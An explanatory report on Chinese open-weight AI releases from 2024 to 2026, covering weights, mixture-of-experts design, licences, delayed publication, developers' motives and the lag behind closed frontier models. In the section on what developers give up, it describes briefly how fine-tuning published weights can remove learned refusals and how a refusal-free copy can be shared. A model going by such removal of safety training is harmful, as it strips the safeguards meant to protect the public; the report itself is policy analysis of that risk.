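# Chinese open-weight model releases and the diffusion of frontier AI capability

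## What does a developer hand over when it publishes a model's weights?

On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, then its most capable language model, as a 1.56-terabyte download on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Customers had been using K3 since July 16, but only through Moonshot's services. After the weights were published, anyone with the considerable hardware required could run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, according to the technology blog Interconnected.

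K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model as a service, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their flagship models. Since 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and other Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models this way by late 2025.

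### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a long calculation. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of the network connect. The surrounding code is short by comparison, and two models with the same code but different weights can have completely different abilities. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in about four bits (half a byte) each. They take up about 1.4 terabytes, which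 is almost the entire download.

A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Post-training uses smaller collections of examples and graded tasks to shape whether the model follows instructions, uses tools or declines certain requests. Because post-training changes the same weights, the model's learned refusals are stored in the same file as its skills.

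Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to get an answer, and it takes far less computation than training. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, reported pre-training K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion weights in use for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight in use per token and inference takes two, because training has to compute corrections to the weights as well as predictions. K2's pre-training therefore took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 32 billion × 1,000, or about 6 × 10¹³, so the computation used to pre-train K2 could generate some 46 billion such answers. The estimate is rough because it ignores post-training and the reading of long prompts, but including them would not close a gap of ten orders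 of magnitude. A company that serves the whole world may well use as much computation on inference as it did on training. Someone who wants one working copy does not have to, and publication gives that person the trained weights for free.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It uses the same kind of algorithm as the original training but starts from good weights, so a small amount can have a large effect. Pre-training K2 took about 1.5 million times as much computation as fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would. The hardware still has to hold the whole model, though, which is a serious engineering job for the largest models. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) described how their company, Applied Compute, had to redesign parts of its training system before it could fine-tune K3 efficiently. They then used K3 as the base for a coding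 agent. Their post appeared on August 28, a month after the weights did.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the Chinese flagships use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. Moonshot AI's K3, for example, has 93 layers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, and all but one of them contain 896 sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and selects 16. Two further experts process every token. The layer combines all 18 outputs and passes the result on. Developers don't assign subjects to the experts, so any specialisation emerges during training.

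Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or under 4 per cent. This active count determines how much computation each token takes, but the memory needed depends on the total, because the next token may go to a different 16 experts and all 896 must be loaded. K3 therefore needs little computation for its size but a lot of memory, which suits a firm serving many users from one installation far better than a hobbyist with a single graphics card.

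Meinhardt and colleagues link the popularity of the mixture-of-experts design in China to US export controls on advanced chips, because the design helps developers short of compute get more performance out of what they have. They regard DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 as particularly effective versions of an idea that others, such as the French company Mistral, had already used. The design has since become standard. A Chinese-language survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), describes DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as sharing a basic architecture but differing in details such as the use of shared experts.

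### Degrees of access

Developers can release a model to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems released in full. Five positions on that gradient matter for who controls a model.

The most closed of the five is the ordinary API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The customer receives only the model's answers. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can update the safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cancel an account or shut the system down. K3 was available only through an API for its first eleven days. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions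 within days because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Even an API provider has only a narrow view of what customers go on to do with the model, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered version on its own machines, so the customer can change the model's behavior without receiving its weights. The developer can read the examples, test the altered model and delete it, and it keeps all the control it has over an ordinary API. But fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training even when the data are harmless, as Tse and colleagues note, so the developer has to check each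 customer's version as well as its own.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses technical control of the model and can restrict its use only through the law. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, posted on the model's Hugging Face page, is fairly restrictive. It lets anybody use, copy, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, with two commercial conditions. A business that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The licence includes a general duty to obey applicable law but forbids no particular use.

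Moonshot can therefore refuse a deal to a large cloud company, or sue it. This gives it real commercial leverage, since Interconnected calculated that almost every cloud platform reselling models passes the revenue threshold. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 on the day of release through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot can do very little against somebody who ignores the licence and has no public business to protect. Licences that do forbid certain uses have not worked well either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

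Permissive licences drop even the commercial conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Users may do everything that K3's licence allows, and may also sell the model as a service at any scale without asking permission. They have to keep the copyright and licence notices but have few other obligations. The developer can prohibit almost no use of the released model, and can only choose different terms for its next one.

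A fully open-source release adds the training data and training code to the weights, so a user can examine what went into the model and, with about as much compute as the original training used, rebuild it. Few developers release this much. Moonshot released part of it with K3. Its announcement, in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), listed a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure alongside the weights. Moonshot did not release the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than claiming "open source". A November article, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), treats the two terms as nearly synonymous in AI, and Bengio and colleagues report continuing disagreement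 about which components a developer must release before a model counts as open source.

Releasing the training data and code along with the weights adds much less to the risk of catastrophic misuse than going from API access to published weights, because a person who wants to repurpose a model needs its weights but not the text it was trained on. The data and code are more useful to someone trying to find out what the developer put into the model.

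### What the developer gives up

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, whatever the licence. If Moonshot took down the K3 page, every existing download would still work. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. A company that hosts a closed model can also fix a flaw for all its users at once, while corrected open weights reach only the people who choose to install them. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as People's Daily reported in November, but people who downloaded K3 can keep using it.

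The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Moonshot, for example, has no record of requests to copies running on other people's hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues found no central source of data on the use of open models, only proxies: download counts, the number of modified versions that people upload, and traffic on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. Download counts don't show whether a university or a criminal group downloaded the model. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source, and that users can run the model without the watermarks that a closed service can add to its output. Z.ai's part in these warnings is more persuasive than a closed competitor's would be, because Z.ai publishes open weights itself.

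Anyone can also modify the model. Applied Compute's coding agent is a benign case, but the procedure that made it can also remove refusals, because they are stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, so far with modest results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant methods for making a model unlearn something withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Fewer people can modify the very largest models, since serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk there to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. But one such actor can post a version without refusals for others to download, and they would need the hardware to run it but not the skill to make it.

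### Trainers, holders and the frontier

Open release separates a model's trainer from its holders. The trainer is the organisation that trained the model and decided whether to publish its weights, which for K3 is Moonshot. A holder is anyone who has a copy of the weights and owns or rents enough hardware to run them, such as Applied Compute for K3. A student who uses K3 through a cloud company is a holder's customer, not a holder. Someone who has K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights on a hard disk but no access to a machine that can load them is not a holder either.

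The frontier is the capability of the best models publicly available at a given date. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the frontier models in July 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed. A near-frontier model matches the level the best closed models reached within about the past year. K3 is an example. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ranked it above the other models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot was testing a product it sells, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier.

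The company that trains a closed model monitors its use and can switch it off, so anyone worried about the model knows whom to approach. When a developer publishes the weights of a near-frontier model, decisions about how to use it pass to everyone who holds a copy, and the developer cannot count or stop them. Who made the model may still matter, because the developer alone chose what to publish and when, and every holder starts with the skills, gaps and refusals that the developer trained into it.

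## What have Chinese developers released since 2024, what do they hold back, and why?

Chinese developers differ in what they release. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their flagship models, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has switched between the two approaches. The published models have grown quickly. The largest open model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in September 2024, had 72 billion parameters, and Moonshot's K3 has nearly forty times as many.

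### The main releases

Most of the 2024 and 2025 dates in this table come from Meinhardt and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen team keeps a dated list of its releases since then. The numbers in brackets are active parameters.

| Launch | Model | Developer | Parameters | Publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 19, 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | up to 72B | Same day; restrictive licences on the 3B and 72B versions |
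| Dec 26, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671B (37B) | Same day; DeepSeek's own licence, with restrictions |
| Jan 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671B (37B) | Same day; MIT |
| Apr 29, 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | up to 235B (22B) | Same day; Apache 2.0 |
| Jul 11, 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1T (32B) | Same day; modified MIT |
| Jul 28, 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 355B (32B) | Same day; MIT |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1T (32B) | Same day; modified MIT |
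| Feb 16, 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 397B (17B) | Same day |
| Late Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 1.6T | Open weights |
| Jul 16, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8T (104B) | 11 days later; Kimi K3 License |
| Aug 3, 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4T (95B) | 9 days later, without some features; Qwen3.8-Max License |
| Oct 23, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8T (104B) | Within 13 days |
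| Nov 4, 2026 | Hy4 | Tencent | 770B (49B) in the August preview | 16 days later |

V4 was DeepSeek's first model with more than a trillion parameters (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Alibaba had passed that size seven months earlier with Qwen3-Max-Preview, but sold that model only as a service. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 by mid-July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, names V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 as open releases that Beijing could have stopped but did not.

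### Launching first and publishing later

In 2024 and 2025, Chinese developers normally published a model's weights on launch day. Since K3, the biggest models have been sold through an API first. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent each waited nine to sixteen days before publishing the weights of their latest flagships. Tencent's delay varies by model. It published the weights of the Hy4 preview at its launch on August 28 (Tencent, 2026) and those of a faster version, Hy4 flash, after two days (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment*, 2026). It published the full Hy4's weights after sixteen days (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026).

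Until a model's weights are released, every paying customer has to buy from the developer. That is probably the main purpose of the delay, because developers commit to publication in advance. Moonshot AI promised in its October 23 launch announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to release the full weights by November 4. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that K3's weights came out a day ahead of schedule. A company waiting for safety test results would have trouble committing to a date, although it could have finished its tests before the launch.

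The model that developers eventually release may also offer less than the one they host. Alibaba calls its hosted model Qwen3.8-Max and the downloadable one Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The hosted version accepts images, can answer without first reasoning at length, has built-in tools and handles a million tokens of context by default. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version accepts only text and always reasons before answering, with a native context of 262,144 tokens that users can extend to about a million. The benchmark scores on that card are for Qwen3.8-Max, so they are an imperfect guide to the downloadable model's performance.

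Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* ("2.4T parameters, Qwen3.8 goes open source, China's very large models converge in design") calls this split a common pattern. Its other example is MiniMax, which published its H3 video model but kept on its own cloud several components that affect the quality of the finished video. Moonshot held back less with K3, whose published weights include image understanding and the million-token context.

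A developer can also weaken a particular skill before releasing a model. Moonshot reduced the hacking data used to train K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The account is Moonshot's own, but it is unusual for a company in this market to volunteer this, since K3.1 Pro competes mainly on coding, which overlaps with hacking.

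### Licences loosened, then tightened

Alibaba and DeepSeek started with fairly restrictive terms. The repository for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 (Qwen, 2024) carries a research licence, and DeepSeek attached its own conditions to V3. DeepSeek then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache licence. Meinhardt and colleagues see this as a general shift and say the success of permissively licensed models put pressure on other developers to open theirs.

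Licences for the largest models of 2026 have instead become more restrictive. Moonshot's 2025 licence for K2 was the MIT License with one added condition, quoted by Willison, that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". Moonshot still used a modified MIT licence for K2.6, according to allthings.how's *Kimi K2.6*. K3's licence was the first to require large resellers to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

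Alibaba wrote similar terms for Qwen3.8 two weeks later. Its naming rule applies at the same thresholds as Moonshot's. Its permission requirement starts at $50 million in group revenue over twelve months, compared with Moonshot's $20 million. However, Wallstreetcn notes that the requirement covers two kinds of business: services that sell model access and "AI Work Assistants". Alibaba sells its own work assistant, QwenWork.

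These licences are good evidence that the companies want to protect their customer base from firms that could sell the same model from bigger data centres. Both still let a bank, a university or a small start-up run the model for free. Dropping the MIT License suggests that the widest possible spread was not the developers' only aim, but they would not have published the models at all if they had wanted to control use.

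### ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba

ByteDance is the clearest exception to the view that Chinese companies release their models openly. It keeps its Doubao family closed, although it has released some other models openly and Meinhardt and colleagues list it as an open developer. According to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026), ByteDance added a new lightweight model, Doubao 2.1 Lite, to its office product, Doubao Work, in October 2026.

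Baidu switched from proprietary to open models in June 2025, when it released Ernie 4.5. Until then, its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models. Z.ai had made the same switch earlier that year.

From 2024, Alibaba published the weights of most Qwen models but sold a larger one, Max, only as a service. Wallstreetcn traces this arrangement through Qwen-Max-0428 and Qwen2.5-Max, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025. This let the company claim one of the world's most widely used open model families while still charging for its best model.

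In January 2026 the Chinese news site The Paper reported that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release model weights in full, while management put more emphasis on API revenue, according to a footnote in Cheung and Wang. They add that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. This is a second-hand account of a private argument, and the part about Zhou is conjecture. Some such dispute is plausible, though, because Alibaba's releases over the following months are hard to explain as a single settled plan.

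In February Alibaba published Qwen3.5, including a version with 397 billion parameters. In April it published two Qwen3.6 models, the larger with only 35 billion. No Qwen3.7 model appears on the team's list of open releases, although Alibaba later used Qwen3.7-Max as a baseline for Qwen3.8. This pattern fits press reports from that spring that Alibaba was moving its flagship models behind an API. The same reports also named Z.ai, but its GLM-5.2 was openly available by the summer.

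Alibaba then reversed course. On August 12 it released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, its first open-weight model in the Max class. It withheld image input and the built-in tools, and the licence requires large resellers to ask permission. The terms look like a compromise between the two camps that The Paper described, with the engineers getting their release and management getting the restrictions, but no one at Alibaba has confirmed this.

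### Fame, trust and customers abroad

Li Zixuan, a product and strategy director at Z.ai, gave the most direct account of a company's motives in a November 2025 interview that Cheung and Wang cite. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Then DeepSeek released R1, and Z.ai's leaders saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and partnerships. Li also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API".

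The timing supports the first reason. R1 appeared in January 2025, and over the next six months Alibaba adopted a more permissive licence, Baidu reversed its policy and Moonshot published K2. These companies were more likely responding to R1's success than independently deciding to favour openness.

Li's second reason is sound for some customers. An American firm that runs GLM on its own servers sends no data to China and cannot lose access if the supplier withdraws the service. But many foreign customers now accept a Chinese API. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which records observations from July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes foreign demand for inference as driving the Chinese labs' growth. A rising share of the labs' revenue comes from outside China, while text models and general assistants earn little at home.

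Open release looks more like advertising for a paid service than a substitute for one. A developer outside China can test Moonshot's model freely and then pay Moonshot to run it, because few companies want to manage such a large model themselves. Chinese developers also give up less revenue by publishing than they would in a country where closed models already earned large sums, because API access earns little in China.

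Developers make money from the attention their open models attract in different ways. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, can sell computing power and business software to people who start with a free Qwen model. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no comparable cloud business and work with partners. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on public-sector clients' premises, and a March 2025 report counted at least 72 local government agencies using localised versions. It is uncertain whether any of this will pay for training the next flagship model. Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and that its valuation rests on its brand and the expectation of state support.

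Fame also helps with hiring and fundraising. Webster describes the attention DeepSeek received as a demonstration to other start-ups seeking investors and talent, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers value open release because it gains them standing among their peers. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 and hiring heavily, according to Peng. Its open models clearly made it famous, but investors may have been paying for the quality of its research, and we can't know how they would have responded if R1 had been closed. The dispute at Alibaba is better evidence that openness matters for hiring, since the people pressing for full release were the engineers, the employees rivals would most like to hire.

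### Too few chips to serve everyone

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only five percent of the computing power of the United States, and that this puts it two years behind. Cheung and Wang take the figure from a text on GitHub. Liang was seeking investment, which gave him a reason to emphasize the shortage, but the order of magnitude is plausible. Cheung and Wang also cite a US congressional commission's figures for AI spending in 2025, which were at least $350 billion for America's four biggest technology firms and under $40 billion for all their Chinese counterparts combined. Chinese spending was therefore about 11 percent of American spending at most, and export controls make each Chinese dollar buy less.

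This kind of shortage affects release policy because the same chips have to train the next model and run the current one for customers. Webster gives this as one reason start-ups publish their models. If cloud companies in other countries run the model, the developer gains users without supplying the hardware. Demand for K3, for example, surged within 48 hours of its launch, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026), and soon exceeded what Moonshot could serve. Once the weights were out, other companies could take on some of those customers.

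Giving the model away is an odd way to deal with having too many customers, because the developer earns no API income from users whom other companies serve. Moonshot could have raised its price instead. Its licence partly answers this objection. A large cloud company has to reach an agreement with Moonshot and may have to pay, so Moonshot can earn something from chips it could never have bought itself.

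The compute shortage does not explain which developers release their model weights. ByteDance works under the same export controls as DeepSeek but keeps Doubao closed. Alibaba runs a huge cloud, yet it has published more models than almost any other developer. Scarce compute gives a small lab a reason to let others host its model, but large companies' decisions seem to depend more on what they sell alongside the model.

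### Help for Chinese chipmakers

Published weights are useful to chipmakers. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its processors, and a rival has to show that important models run well without it. When a model's weights are published, the rival's engineers can tune their chips and software to that model. Liang told investors that Chinese products were rapidly breaking down Nvidia's advantage, although he said four Huawei chips were equivalent to one of Nvidia's.

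Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, describes seeing clusters of processors from Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame, MetaX and Huawei at the Shanghai conference. Labels typically described them as tested or ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or MiniMax. Z.ai had also trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend processors.

Open release helps Chinese chipmakers, but it is much less clear that developers publish for that reason. Practitioners at the conference described adapting models to Chinese chips as an extra burden, and Triolo expects Moonshot to keep training its flagship models on Nvidia hardware for as long as it can get enough. A developer that only wanted Huawei to optimise a model could send Huawei the weights privately. The benefit matters more to Beijing, which wants an industry that American export controls cannot stop, than to the companies that decide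 what to publish.

### Cheaper than the American models

Chinese developers' models are priced below the best-known American ones. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put the price of Moonshot's K3 API at a third of Claude Fable 5's. Alibaba's international prices for Qwen3.8 were 40 per cent of Anthropic's Opus 5 prices for input and 24 per cent for output, according to Zhu's *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* ("Alibaba formally launches Qwen3.8, with the largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, due to go open source next week") (2026). These prices are per token, so a model that needs more tokens for the same job loses some of the advantage. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) called K3 only slightly cheaper than its Western competitors.

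Low prices alone are no reason to publish a model's weights, because a closed model can be cheap too. Publication also lets hosts compete, which ought to push the price down towards the cost of running the model. This had not happened on the day K3 was released, when most hosts charged the same as Moonshot, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The licence may help to keep the price up.

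K3.1 Pro came out in October at $2 and $10. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). American companies can evidently match Chinese prices with some of their closed models. Webster suggests that cheap open models would suit Chinese leaders who wanted to respond to US chip controls by challenging American companies' business, but the developers' own conduct looks like ordinary competition for customers.

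### What Beijing encourages

The Chinese government has favoured open technology since well before the current models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters did not have large language models in mind. More recent policies include tailored financial support for open-source AI projects from some local governments, and a suggestion that universities count open-source contributions when assessing academics.

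The Chinese government has its own reasons for wanting the weights public. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. China can also offer open models to poorer countries, and in July 2026, 29 states signed up as founding members of a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. This is more a hope than a finding, since a government that has downloaded the weights can run them under whatever rules it likes, though it will depend more on China if it also rents a Chinese cloud to run them.

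This support does not amount to an order. DeepSeek seems to have built its early models with little or no direct state help, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after V3 had made the company known. Lab leaders told Graylin in Shanghai that they had felt no government pressure to close their weights, though they might not have told a foreign visitor if they had. They described Alibaba's more closed stance on certain models as a business decision. The state probably neither requires nor forbids openness, since Doubao is closed and K3 is open. The state and the labs may be growing closer, since DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, though it still intends to publish its weights.

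President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control when he opened the Shanghai conference on July 17, 2026, the day after K3's launch. In the first of his four views on AI development, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Near the end of the speech, he asked for better measures against loss of control.

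Analysts disagree about how much weight to give the first part. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, sees openness as central to all four points and as a long-term commitment. Webster thinks the speech reflects a tension that Beijing has not resolved. He notes that official documents routinely pair development with security, and that Xi has used a version of the formula since 2014.

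The two readings are closer than they appear, because Loke uses "openness" broadly, to include sharing know-how and infrastructure, and considers it almost irrelevant whether future Chinese AI has open weights. On either reading, Xi left officials free to stop the release of a particular model. That month, Chinese authorities were already considering limits on exports of the most advanced models, according to Reuters and the Financial Times.

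### Do followers open and leaders close?

A common economic argument links many of these motives. The company with the best model can charge a high price because customers have no comparable alternative, so it keeps the weights private. A company that trails the leader cannot charge that price, so it gives its model away to gain users and reputation and to weaken the leader's hold on the market. If the argument is right, Chinese developers will stop releasing their models openly when they catch up.

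Much of the record is consistent with developers opening models to gain ground on competitors and keeping closed the ones they can sell. The American leaders keep their best models closed. Z.ai and Baidu opened theirs after DeepSeek had overtaken them in public attention. For two years, Alibaba released the weights of its second-best models and sold access to its best. The American start-up Reflection, which is trying to break into the market, also unveiled an open model in October 2026.

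K3.1 Pro does not fit well with the argument that developers release weights while they are behind and stop once they lead. When it launched, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the other leading American models, according to Willison. Moonshot published the weights on roughly the day it had promised, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed. The argument could still hold if being behind includes customers, revenue and computing power, where Moonshot probably was a follower despite its benchmark score. But in that case, a high score alone is not enough to predict when a developer will stop releasing weights.

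The changes in licences and timing suggest a more gradual shift, in which developers keep back a few more of the rights and features that bring in money as their models become more valuable, but still publish the weights. Rivalry within China discourages them from withholding more. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and promised to release its weights. By July 21 Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8 and said that its weights would follow soon, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Alibaba had kept its Max line closed for two years before Moonshot promised customers a comparable model they could download.

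## How far behind the closed frontier are the released models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Evaluators build a single scale for all the models, which is the hard part, and then find the date when a closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model.

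### One scale for many tests

Few models have taken exactly the same tests, and a score of 60 per cent shows less ability on an easy test than on a hard one. Evaluators can still compare two models through a third that has taken both tests, as in this invented example. Model A solves 60 per cent of test 1 and model B solves 60 per cent of test 2. Model C solves 80 per cent of test 1 but only 60 per cent of test 2, so test 2 is harder. C's odds of success fell from 4 to 1 on test 1 to 1.5 to 1 on test 2, a factor of about 2.7. The same factor would cut A's odds from 1.5 to 1 on test 1 to about 0.56 to 1 on test 2, a score of 36 per cent. B scored 60 per cent on test 2, so B is stronger than A.

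Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, assigns each model a capability and each question a difficulty. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the two. Software then estimates all the capabilities and difficulties at once by finding the values that best fit the recorded results.

### Epoch's three to four months

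The research group Epoch AI uses a version of this idea for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. The units are arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on this index. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025. K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it was released. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

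Epoch AI makes this comparison for every day in a period and averages the results. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months for the year so far.

The four-month figure relies on a more generous rule than the K2.6 example. ECI scores are uncertain, and K2.6's plausible range runs from about 148 to 159. Epoch therefore repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random and recalculates the scores. If an open model beats an earlier frontier model in at least 5 per cent of these samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up. If K2.6 passed this test against every closed model released before February 5, 2026, but failed it against the ones Anthropic and OpenAI released that day, its lag would be two and a half months instead of five. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate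 score to be higher, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

Six months is probably the better figure, since a model that comes out ahead in one sample out of twenty has probably not caught up. Epoch's other measure, the average gap in points, also supports a longer estimate. That gap was 8 points in 2026, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so at the frontier's recent speed 8 points is closer to eight months than to four.

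Epoch separately estimates that Chinese models trail American models by an average of seven months. That comparison groups models by country, so American open models such as Meta's Llama count on the American side. Until about mid-2024, the best open models were often American, which probably explains part of the difference from Epoch's three-month figure.

### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

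The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It evaluated V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI converts the capabilities to a points scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

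The closest American match for V4 was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models over time, which are also roughly eight months apart.

This result depends heavily on a few tests. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 scored within a point of Opus 4.6 or above it, and Opus 4.6 was less than three months old. Most of V4's deficit came from three other tests. It scored 46 per cent against Opus 4.6's 63 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles; 44 against 60 on PortBench, a programming test; and 32 against 46 on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI weights each domain equally, and the puzzles and the hacking challenges were the only tests V4 took in their domains, so those two tests account for about two fifths of its result. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

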